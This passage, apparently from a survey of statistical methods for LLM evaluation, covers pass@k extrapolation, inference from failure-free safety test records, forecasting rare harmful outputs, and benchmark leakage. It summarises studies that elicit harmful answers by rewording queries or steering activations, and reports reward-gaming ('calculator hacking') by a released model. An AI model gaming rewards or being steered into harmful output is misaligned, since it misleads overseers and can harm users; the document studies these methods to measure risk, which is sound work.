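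In a small version of one of their constructions, one benchmark has success rates spread uniformly between 0 and 1, while on another, half the items have a success rate of about 21% and half about 79%. After three attempts per item, both benchmarks are expected to have a quarter of their items at each of 0, 1, 2 and 3 passes, so adding more items with three attempts each could never distinguish them. After 100 attempts, about 1% of the items on the first benchmark would remain unsolved, compared with fewer than one in a billion on the second.

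Singh and Singh measured this ambiguity with public data from older Llama models, which attempted each problem 10,000 times. The table shows the share of problems expected to remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the range of values consistent with the results of 16 or 64 attempts. The ranges assume the evaluator knows the exact distribution of passes, as if from an unlimited number of problems.

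| Problems and model | Share unsolved | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09%–16.8% | 6.6%–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003%–7.6% | 3.1%–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21%–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3%–77.5% | 71.3% |

The difficult items are those that look impossible in a short run but not in a long one. An item with a success rate of 0.5% has an 8% chance of at least one pass in 16 attempts, but a 99% chance in 1,000.

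To go beyond r, Kazdan and colleagues assume that F is a Beta distribution. They choose its two parameters, α and β, to make the observed numbers of passes as probable as possible. The prediction is then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

They also use more of the budget on the items with the fewest passes, because these matter most at large k. On mathematics problems, coding problems and harmful requests, their predictions came closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 attempts. One earlier method, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic plot, sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%.

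But the Beta assumption can fail badly. On GSM8K, one of the 127 problems had a success rate of 0.13%, and all the others were above 20%. Singh and Singh fitted a Beta distribution to the expected results of 64 attempts. It predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the actual figure was about 200 times higher. A smooth curve that fits 126 fairly easy problems puts almost no weight near zero, where the remaining problem is. The narrow range in the table shows that the 64-attempt data contained enough information to avoid this error.

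### Predicting 60 attempts from five

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) replace the single Beta distribution with a weighted mixture of one to four Beta distributions, using a standard statistical criterion to choose the number. They tested the method on 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts per task. They gave it five random attempts per task and compared its predictions with the standard estimates from all 80. The table shows the average absolute errors at k = 60, in percentage points.

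| Tasks | pass@60, plug-in | pass@60, mixture | pass^60, plug-in | pass^60, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions, 20 models | 12.3 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 5.8 |
| Five other mathematics competitions, 4 model settings | 8.8 | 3.8 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| 3,600 graduate-level questions, 4 model settings | 17.9 | 1.6 | 14.5 | 1.8 |

The plug-in is a weak baseline here because it predicts a pass@60 of almost exactly 1 for a task with one pass in five attempts and 0 for a task with none. Averaged over tasks, its pass@60 is therefore nearly the share of tasks with at least one pass in the first five attempts.

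The criterion selected a single Beta distribution in 95% of all the fits, including every fit to the graduate-level questions with five attempts, so the gain doesn't come from using a mixture either. Most of the results therefore support the simpler model of Kazdan and colleagues. Five attempts couldn't support a much more complex model, because they determine only five averages of powers of θ, and a mixture of two Beta distributions already has five parameters.

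The mixture did worst on the second group of competitions, where its predictions of pass^60 were off by about 10 points. These benchmarks have only 30 to 53 tasks each, which is little data for fitting a distribution. When the evaluator had at least k attempts per task, the standard estimate was more accurate than the mixture in every group. For pass@k on the first group, the standard estimate had an average error of 0.9 points and the mixture 1.7. Tironi and colleagues recommend the mixture only when k exceeds the number of attempts per task and for computing error bars.

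On one competition with 30 tasks, those error bars, which were 95% intervals from five attempts, were 25 to 30 points wide on average. All 60 intervals (20 models on three measures) contained the 80-attempt estimate. This is weaker evidence for the intervals than it looks, because they allow for the selection of tasks from a larger population, while the 80-attempt estimates are for the same 30 tasks.

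The study also stops at 80 attempts, so it doesn't test predictions for 1,000, where the GSM8K forecast failed. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, also fit a shared prior across tasks to predict pass@k from small samples. Any such method depends on the hardest tasks resembling the low end of the fitted distribution.

### Items the model may never pass

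*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* reports a 90% posterior probability that an agent passes the hardest task in a set on at least 3% of attempts, and concludes that an agent able to keep retrying will eventually pass every task. A Beta prior would lead to that conclusion whatever the results, because it gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero. With a uniform prior, the predicted chance of at least one pass in the next 1,000 attempts is still 99% after ten failures. If the evaluator had started with a 10% probability that the model could never pass the item, and otherwise used the uniform prior, the predicted chance would be about 45%.

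This choice affects real benchmarks. In the CodeContests data, 87 of the 140 problems had no pass in 10,000 attempts. Singh and Singh estimated that 71.3% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts if those 87 had success rates of zero, and 67.8% if each had a small positive rate.

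## Drawing conclusions from a record without failures

Many safety tests end without a failure. Suppose an evaluator sends an AI system 1,000 requests from some source, and the dangerous behaviour never appears. The evaluator wants to know whether it will appear when the system handles far more requests. Finite and infinite exchangeability models differ most sharply on this question, because "no failure in the next million trials" and "no failure ever" can have very different probabilities.

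A trial is *clean* if the model doesn't fail on it. In this section, θ is the long-run share of clean trials, so the failure rate is 1 − θ.

### The probability of no failures at all

With a uniform prior, the posterior density of θ after n clean trials is (n + 1)θⁿ. Like the Beta priors in the previous section, it assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. No number of clean trials can change that, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, which is already zero.

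Now consider N trials in total, of which the evaluator has run n. Under the uniform prior, every total from 0 to N is equally probable, so all N trials are clean with probability 1/(N + 1). By the same argument, the first n are clean with probability 1/(n + 1). Zabell divides one by the other:

$$P(\text{all }N\text{ clean}\mid\text{first }n\text{ clean})=\frac{1/(N+1)}{1/(n+1)}=\frac{n+1}{N+1}$$

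The posterior for θ gives the same answer. With m = N − n trials to come,

$$\int_0^1\theta^{m}\,(n+1)\,\theta^{n}\,d\theta=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

The two results are consistent because this fraction falls to zero as N grows. It is positive for any finite N because the failure rate may be tiny without being zero. After 1,000 clean trials, there is about a 0.1% probability that the failure rate is below one in a million, and about the same probability that the next million trials are all clean. But any failure rate above zero will eventually produce a failure if the trials never stop.

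A fixed bank has a finite number of items. If the 1,000 trials covered half of a bank of 2,000 items, each with one fixed result, the probability that the whole bank contains no failures is 1,001/2,001, or about 50%. If they covered the whole bank, the probability is 1. In both cases, a failure rate of exactly zero still has probability zero under the infinite-population posterior.

Random selection also gives a guarantee that doesn't need a prior. If exactly one item in the bank fails, a random draw of n items misses it with probability m/N, the fraction of the bank not run. If more items fail, the draw is less likely to miss them all. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure whenever the bank contains one, the evaluator therefore has to run 95% of the bank.

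### One thousand clean trials

Under the uniform prior, after n trials without a failure, the probability that the failure rate exceeds ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 5% with n = 1,000 gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate. The probability that the next 100 trials are all clean is 1,001/1,101, or about 91%. This probability falls to about 50% for the next 1,000 trials and about 0.1% for the next million.

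The posterior mean of the failure rate is 1/(n + 2), so the expected number of failures in the next million trials is about 998. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead multiplies the observed failure rate by the expected number of queries. After a clean record, this simpler rule predicts no failures for any number of queries.

With a Beta(½, ½) prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, the probability that the next m trials are all clean is roughly

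$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+m}}$$

This is about 71% for the next 1,000 trials and 3% for the next million.

The evaluator could also give some prior probability w to a failure rate of exactly zero and spread the rest uniformly. A clean record then raises w to

$$w_n=\frac{w(n+1)}{wn+1}$$

and the next m trials are all clean with probability wₙ + (1 − wₙ)(n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The table compares these priors after 1,000 clean trials.

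| Prior | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Next 100 all clean | Next 1,000 all clean | Next million all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.30% | 91% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 0.19% | 95% | 71% | 3% |
| 0.1% on a rate of zero, rest uniform | 0.23% | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 1% on a rate of zero, rest uniform | 0.06% | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 50% on a rate of zero, rest uniform | 0 | 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.9% |

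All five priors give at least a 91% probability of no failures in the next 100 trials, but for the next million trials that probability ranges from 0.1% to 99.9%. Moving one thousandth of the prior probability to a failure rate of zero raises the forecast for the next million from 0.1% to 50%.

The data can't settle this disagreement. A run of 1,000 trials without a failure has a probability of 90% if the failure rate is one in 10,000, 99.9% if it is one in a million, and 100% if it is zero. The record therefore barely changes the relative prior weights of these three rates. Over the next million trials, though, the expected number of failures is about 100 at the first rate, one at the second and zero at the third.

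The weight on a failure rate of exactly zero can stand for every rate too small to matter over the forecast horizon. Over a million trials, for example, a rate of one in a trillion gives almost the same forecast as a rate of zero. An evaluator can therefore put weight on zero even for a model that samples its answers at random, whose true rate may be slightly higher. The evaluator still needs a reason to believe in rates that low, such as knowledge of what prevents the failure.

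### Can a clean record support a universal claim?

Philosophers discussed this problem as the confirmation of universal generalisations, such as "all crows are black". Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, compared crows with counters in a bag. Someone who has drawn n white counters from a bag of N can assign probability (n + 1)/(N + 1) to all N being white, and can raise that probability by drawing most of the counters. But past, present and future crows vastly outnumber observed crows, a "fatal difference" that leaves the probability that all crows are black close to zero. The forecast for the next few cases doesn't depend on N, so Broad still gave simple induction a modest role.

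The calculation predates Broad's paper. Zabell traces it to the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799, and traces the objection to at least 1842, when the philosopher J. J. Fries raised it.

Broad also worried about what he called a "fair selection". Nobody can observe future crows, and most observers see crows in only one region. Suppose all n observed cases come from an accessible group of size ν and provide no information about the rest. The probability that all N cases agree is then at most

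$$\frac{n+1}{(\nu+1)(N-\nu+1)}$$

For example, a bank might have 1,000 prompts in English and 1,000 in other languages. If the evaluator runs only the English prompts, sees no failures, and treats the other prompts as unrelated, the probability that the whole bank is clean is only 0.1%. It was 50% when the 1,000 prompts run without failure were drawn at random from the whole bank.

One reply, which Zabell calls "stonewalling", is to accept the result. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan argued in 1838 that no finite experience can make it probable that the future will always match the past. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes a later example in which he gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against 1,000 further cases all agreeing with the first 100. De Morgan regarded such probabilities as minimums that other knowledge could raise.

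Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, thought the uniform prior misdescribed what people believe, because after n agreeing cases it gives a probability of only 50% that the next n + 1 will agree. He and Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving a positive prior probability to the law that all cases agree. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the consequences. If that prior probability is ½, as in the last row of the table, the chance of a failure on the next trial after n trials without one is 1/(n + 2)². After 1,000 such trials, that is about one in a million, compared with one in 1,002 under the uniform prior. Jeffreys published a version for finite populations in 1933.

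Zabell defends this approach by arguing that leaving out the law is not neutral, because a uniform prior amounts to certainty, before any data, that the law is false. This seems right, but it doesn't tell an evaluator how much probability to give the law, and the table shows how much the conclusion depends on that probability.

The conclusion also depends on which failure rates are considered plausible if the law is false. If all are equally plausible, a record of n clean trials multiplies the odds of the law by n + 1. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider priors that favour low failure rates, with a density for the success rate θ proportional to θ^(α−1), which make the factor n/α + 1. With α = 1,000, a run of 1,000 clean trials only doubles the odds, because a model with a very low failure rate would probably have produced the same record.

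The philosopher Rudolf Carnap derived forecasts from axioms rather than from a prior on θ, but his system also gave universal laws a probability of zero in an endless sequence. Zabell (1996), in *Confirming universal generalizations*, traced this to one axiom, which makes the forecast for an outcome depend only on the number of trials and how often that outcome has occurred. A minimal change to the axiom produces a system that differs only in being able to confirm such laws. Holm (2013) instead obtained positive probabilities with a rule that corrects Carnap's method as evidence arrives.

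A failure rate of zero also doesn't mean that there are no failures. Wagenmakers and colleagues note that a sequence with a few early failures and none afterwards has a long-run failure rate of zero. Such sequences have probability zero in an infinitely exchangeable model, but a developer who fixes a model after its first failures could easily produce one. Broad (1944) considered a bag that keeps growing while the number of exceptions in it stays fixed, so the proportion of exceptions approaches zero. If one prompt in a million causes a failure, a million random requests, with repeats allowed, all succeed with probability 37%, so a long run without failures can be quite likely even when the universal claim is false.

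### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant, often have only test records with no failures. Some use *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the few prior probabilities that the evidence can justify, then finds the most pessimistic forecast that any prior consistent with them would give.

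In the simplest version, the assessor gives a probability p that the software has no faults at all, and says nothing about the failure rate if it does. The forecast is lowest when the rest of the prior sits at a single failure rate x:

$$\min_{x}\ \frac{p+(1-p)(1-x)^{n+m}}{p+(1-p)(1-x)^{n}}$$

If the prior probability of no faults is p = ½ and 1,000 trials have been clean, the probability that the next 100 are all clean is at least 97%. For the next 1,000 it is at least 83%, and for the next million at least 50%. Haldane's prior also gives a 50% chance of no faults, but its forecasts for all three are 99.9% or higher. The 83% minimum is reached when the only possible nonzero failure rate is about one in 1,100. A lower rate would cause fewer failures in the next 1,000 trials, while a higher rate would have made the clean record less likely.

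For an unlimited horizon, the guaranteed probability never rises above 50%, however long the clean record becomes, because the other half of the prior could always sit at a failure rate too low for the record to reveal. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) proves more generally that, as the horizon grows, the worst-case forecast shrinks to the smallest posterior probability of fault-free software that the assessor's statements allow.

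They also calculated how many trials without failure an assessor needs to support three claims. Their conservative assessor accepts only the probabilities that a uniform prior assigns to three ranges of the failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000.

| Claim | Clean trials needed, uniform prior | Clean trials needed, worst-case prior |
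|---|---|---|
| Next 46 all clean, probability 99.0% | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| Next 500 all clean, probability 90.2% | 4,602 | 49,322 |
| Next 1,000 all clean, probability 82.2% | 4,602 | 51,882 |

The worst-case prior requires about ten times as many trials, even though it agrees with the uniform prior on all three ranges. For the first claim, it puts 99.99% of the probability on a failure rate of about one in 4,200. This prior shows which claims the stated evidence can support, and Salako and Muhammad say that it doesn't represent the assessor's beliefs. The worst-case prior also depends on the claim, so an analysis that is conservative for the next 46 trials may not be conservative for the next 1,000.

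If a test produces a failure and the fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing this. For the first claim, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 to 9,229 trials under the uniform prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 under the worst-case prior.

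All of these calculations treat trials as independent given the failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, when the prior evidence is weak, further clean runs can lower a conservative assessor's confidence. A long clean run could mean that the failure rate is low or that each result tends to repeat the previous one. Near-duplicate prompts could cause such repetition in an AI evaluation.

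### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

An evaluator can also reduce dependence on the prior by getting more information from each trial. Two queries may both receive a refusal even though one had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the other had a chance of one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for a small set of queries and use the largest values to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

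Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Their forecast assumes that, for large n,

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-\gamma}$$

where they estimate C and γ from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 reaches one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, so the formula shrinks it by another third for every further factor of ten. For the riskiest of 100,000 queries, the forecast is about 1.7%.

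Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by about 3.5 orders of magnitude or more on average.

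The study also included a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. That experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for useful instructions, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The study's largest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same source. For a deployment of billions of queries, nobody could check the assumed formula in advance, so it would play much the same role as the prior in the earlier table.

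Measuring small elicitation probabilities is expensive. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts will all be clean with probability 95%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, got usable estimates of such probabilities from 500 samples by using *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by

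$$\frac{\text{its probability under the original model}}{\text{its probability under the altered model}}$$

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on an automated judge that can make mistakes.

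The same study shows how misleading a short clean record can be. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful queries, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. After 10,000 random samples per query, Llama had answered 74.0% of the queries harmfully at least once, and Olmo 17.9%.

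Rewording a query also had large effects. For one query about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewrites. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of all the rewrites to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they apparently split the rewrites at random, so almost every original query would have had versions in both sets. The test is therefore better evidence about new wordings of known requests than about new requests.

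In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare prompts that trigger a chosen behaviour, without access to the model's weights. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and generates similar prompts from them, repeating until it reaches the behaviour. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and half of the final prompts trigger the behaviour, its estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5, or one in 2,000. They tested 12 models for very long answers, and ten of them also for endless repetition, with as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities apply to artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

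OpenAI has tested forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the replies for misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. To avoid dividing by zero when a behaviour never appeared, they estimated rates as (K + ½)/(N + 1), the posterior mean under the Beta(½, ½) prior, where K is the number of failures in N conversations.

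They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred at a rate of 0.003%. Under a uniform prior, it takes about 100,000 conversations without that misbehaviour to bring the 95% upper limit on its rate that low. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer than assuming the previous model's rate, but across all 20 behaviours it was no more accurate on average.

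The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that, with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. More simulated conversations would not have removed the error caused by these differences, because the simulated replies were not exchangeable with the real ones.

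## Testing the infinite-population claim against simulations and new items

Researchers have tested the infinite model's forecasts by simulating results from a known θ, and by writing new items and checking whether scores on them match the original scores. The model predicts the simulated results well but often predicts scores on new items badly.

### Simulations with a known θ

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova drew 100 values of θ from a uniform distribution. For each value, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true θ. With 100 items, the usual normal-theory interval (±1.96 standard errors) contained it only 92.5% of the time.

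Part of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores, for which this interval has zero width. When θ is uniform, every score is equally likely, so 2/(n + 1) of evaluations give a perfect or zero score, which is half of them with three items, 18% with ten and 2% with 100. At 100 items, these evaluations account for 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses.

Intervals from the Beta posterior remained reliable at every size, and so did the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every θ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that θ instead of from the score. For ten passes on ten items, it runs from 72% to 100%, and the Beta interval is almost the same.

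The Beta posterior was almost certain to pass this test, because Bayes' rule guarantees that 95% posterior intervals contain θ in 95% of evaluations on average when θ is drawn from the prior used in the analysis. In a harder test, Bowyer and colleagues drew θ from a different distribution. The Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the normal-theory interval, and often better.

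They also simulated items in groups, such as questions about the same passage. Each group had its own success rate, and the typical correlation between two items in a group was about 0.6, which is high but below what Qiu estimated for mathematics templates. In small evaluations, neither the usual standard error nor the clustered one gave correct coverage. Only a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group gave correct coverage at every size. Here too, the analysis used the distributions that generated the data, and the success rates of real passages may follow a different pattern.

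### Simulated and real evaluation results

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared many more methods while developing evalstats, a statistics package for small evaluations. The simulations for pass/fail items used 12 fixed pass rates between 2% and 98%. Arawjo also drew small random subsets from full benchmark runs and counted how often each interval contained the full benchmark's average. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

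| Interval | Simulated, 15 items | Simulated, 100 items | Real, 15 items | Real, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal theory | 69% | 91% | 85% | 95% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 91% | 86% | 95% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Beta(½, ½) posterior | 96% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The bootstrap, which resamples the recorded results with replacement, does no better than normal theory because if all ten items pass, every resample contains only passes. The problem is worst when the true pass rate is near 0% or 100%. At a true rate of 2%, 82% of ten-item samples contain no passes. In its worst setting, the normal-theory interval covered the true rate 17% of the time, compared with 91% for the Wilson interval.

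Arawjo also found that the method Bowyer and colleagues proposed for comparing two models on the same questions deteriorates beyond about 125 items. It draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. With many items, probably very few candidates fit well.

Simulations are good at finding faults like these, but they check the infinite model's arithmetic and not its central assumption, because the program supplies θ in every simulated evaluation. The tests on real data don't check the assumption either, because they draw items at random from a finite bank and estimate that bank's average. Neither kind of test can show whether another batch of items would have the same success rate.

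### Rebuilding ImageNet

The most direct test is to rebuild the benchmark with new items. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested models from a decade of research.

Write θ for a model's long-run accuracy on images from the original process and θ′ for its accuracy on images from the new one. Then

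$$\text{old score}-\text{new score}=(\text{old score}-\theta)+(\theta-\theta')+(\theta'-\text{new score})$$

If the infinite-population model covers both the original and the new images, θ and θ′ are equal and the two scores differ only by chance. The best ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the original images (95% interval 82.5% to 83.2%) and 72.2% on 10,000 new ones. Chance would explain a difference of about one point, but the score fell by 10.7 points.

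Researchers had tuned models on the old images for years, which could have inflated the old scores. But later models, which had the most opportunity to benefit from this, lost less than earlier ones. AlexNet, a much older network, fell by 12.5 points. Across all the models, the relation was close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2\%$$

On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, and accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their original ImageNet accuracies. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) still attributes most of the drops to this kind of distribution shift.

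The new images were harder partly because of how Recht and colleagues matched them to ImageNet's. They measured an image's quality by the share of annotators who agreed with its label, and chose new images so that these shares matched those of ImageNet. But with only about ten annotators per image, some mediocre images got high shares by luck. High shares were more often due to luck among the new candidates, because these were of lower quality on average than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a filter.

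Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, illustrate this with a simple model in which true quality follows a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and Beta(α + 1, β) in ImageNet. Matching on the judgements of r annotators then produces a mixture:

$$\frac{r}{r+\alpha+\beta}\ \text{ImageNet quality}\;+\;\frac{\alpha+\beta}{r+\alpha+\beta}\ \text{candidate quality}$$

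With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, 29% of the mixture has the quality of unfiltered candidates. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the real images to 40 new annotators each, the average share of annotators who selected an image was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference left 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. This remainder is still larger than the sampling error, even though the replication was designed to follow the original procedure closely.

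### Leaked items and harder items

Language models may also score lower on new items because their training data contained the original ones. In 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* applied the replication approach to language models by testing them on newly written problems in the style of GSM8K. A drop in score on new problems can indicate leakage, but new problems can also be harder or easier than the old ones.

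Rewritten problems were apparently easier than the originals in a test for *VeRA* (2026), a method for generating variants of reasoning problems. GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the 1,319 original GSM8K test problems and 98.6% on one rewritten version of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 97.1% to 98.6%. The number of problems that both models missed fell from 28 to 10, which suggests that rewriting had removed some faulty questions or answers. If any of the original problems had leaked, removing these faults would have hidden part of the leak's effect on the scores.

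An evaluator can separate the two explanations with a reference model that has seen neither set of items. If the new items are harder, the reference model's score should fall too. An experiment in *CoEval* (2026) provides suitable numbers. A small model, trained to memorise 200 public science questions, scored 100% on them and 74% on 100 new ones. GPT-4o mini, an older model that served as the clean comparison, went from 84.5% to 81%. Subtracting the reference model's drop gives

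$$(100-74)-(84.5-81)=22.5\ \text{points}$$

as the estimated effect of memorisation. Treating all the scores as independent, the margin of error is about 13 points. After 200 passes in 200 items, the usual posterior interval for θ would have run from 98% to 100%.

This calculation assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models equally. That may not be true, since weaker models lost more accuracy in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results. Using several reference models of different strengths would be better, because the evaluator could then fit a line like the one above and see whether the tested model falls below it.

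Recent evidence of leakage is strong, but the effect of leakage on scores is harder to determine. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) by giving them some solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test questions with their reference answers, including 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Counting all these items as wrong lowered its GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

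The lower scores are minimum estimates, because a model might have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. The published GSM8K figures imply that it answered about 92% of the leaked problems correctly and about 86% of the others. That gap is much smaller than the fall to 17.2%. But some of the other problems may also have leaked, since the search counted only exact copies of the whole question and answer. Neither calculation shows how well the model would do on new problems.

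The same paper reports results on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changed tasks may be harder, so these drops don't measure leakage alone. Separate evidence suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen some hidden tests. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, it gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the tests for another benchmark, Terminal-Bench.

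| Comparison | Original score | Original 95% error bar (points) | New score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model tested | 98.4% | ±0.3 | 95.5% | −2.9 |
| ImageNet, best model tested | 82.9% | ±0.4 | 72.2% | −10.7 |
| GSM8K, GPT-5 on rewritten problems | 96.7% | ±1.0 | 98.6% | +1.9 |
| Science questions, memorising model | 100% | −1.8 | 74% | −26 |
| DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro on changed tasks | 83.8% | at most ±7.7 | 68.0% | −15.8 |

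The change exceeds the original error bar in every row. These benchmarks are hardly typical, though, because people tend to rebuild a benchmark when they already suspect a problem, and the memorising model was built to fail.

Removing suspect items takes less work than writing new ones. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that excluding contaminated tasks lowered the success rates of the ten leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% of their original values. For a submission that solves 75% of the 500 tasks, a drop that large would be about 9 points, more than twice the usual error bar of ±3.8 points. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, all ten success rates fell by more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on shorter tasks. Models may rely more on memory when a bug is hard to fix, but some of the drop could also occur because the remaining tasks differ in difficulty.

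### Private items and items with dates

Recht and colleagues describe a cleaner design, in which a benchmark's makers collect more items than they need, split them at random, and hide one part for several years. A random split gives both parts the same expected difficulty. If a model later does much better on the public part, the likely cause is leakage or tuning on the public items. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden part for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

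Some benchmarks now keep items private, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 software tasks written by experts, of which 76 are private. Its makers also checked the tasks for similarity to 93 public datasets. But with so few tasks, comparing public and private scores can reveal only severe leakage. For a model that solves half the tasks, the difference in success rate between the 24 public tasks and the 76 private ones has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, even if the split was random.

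Scores on the private part of a benchmark also can't reveal every kind of over-preparation. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes leaked items from overtraining on a type of task. Training a model on thousands of similar puzzles raises its scores on both the public and private parts. The higher scores are valid for claims about similar puzzles, but it is an error to read them as evidence of general reasoning.

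New items can also differ from old ones because the world has changed. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets whose items have dates. Predicting each year's score from only the previous year's results reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest available results were 12 months old instead of one.

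If items from different years were exchangeable, the older results would be as informative as the recent ones, and averaging them all would normally give the best forecast. The direction of the change also varied. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent scientific citations but better on questions about more recent news, so an evaluator can't correct for age by always subtracting a few points.

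### What more items cannot fix

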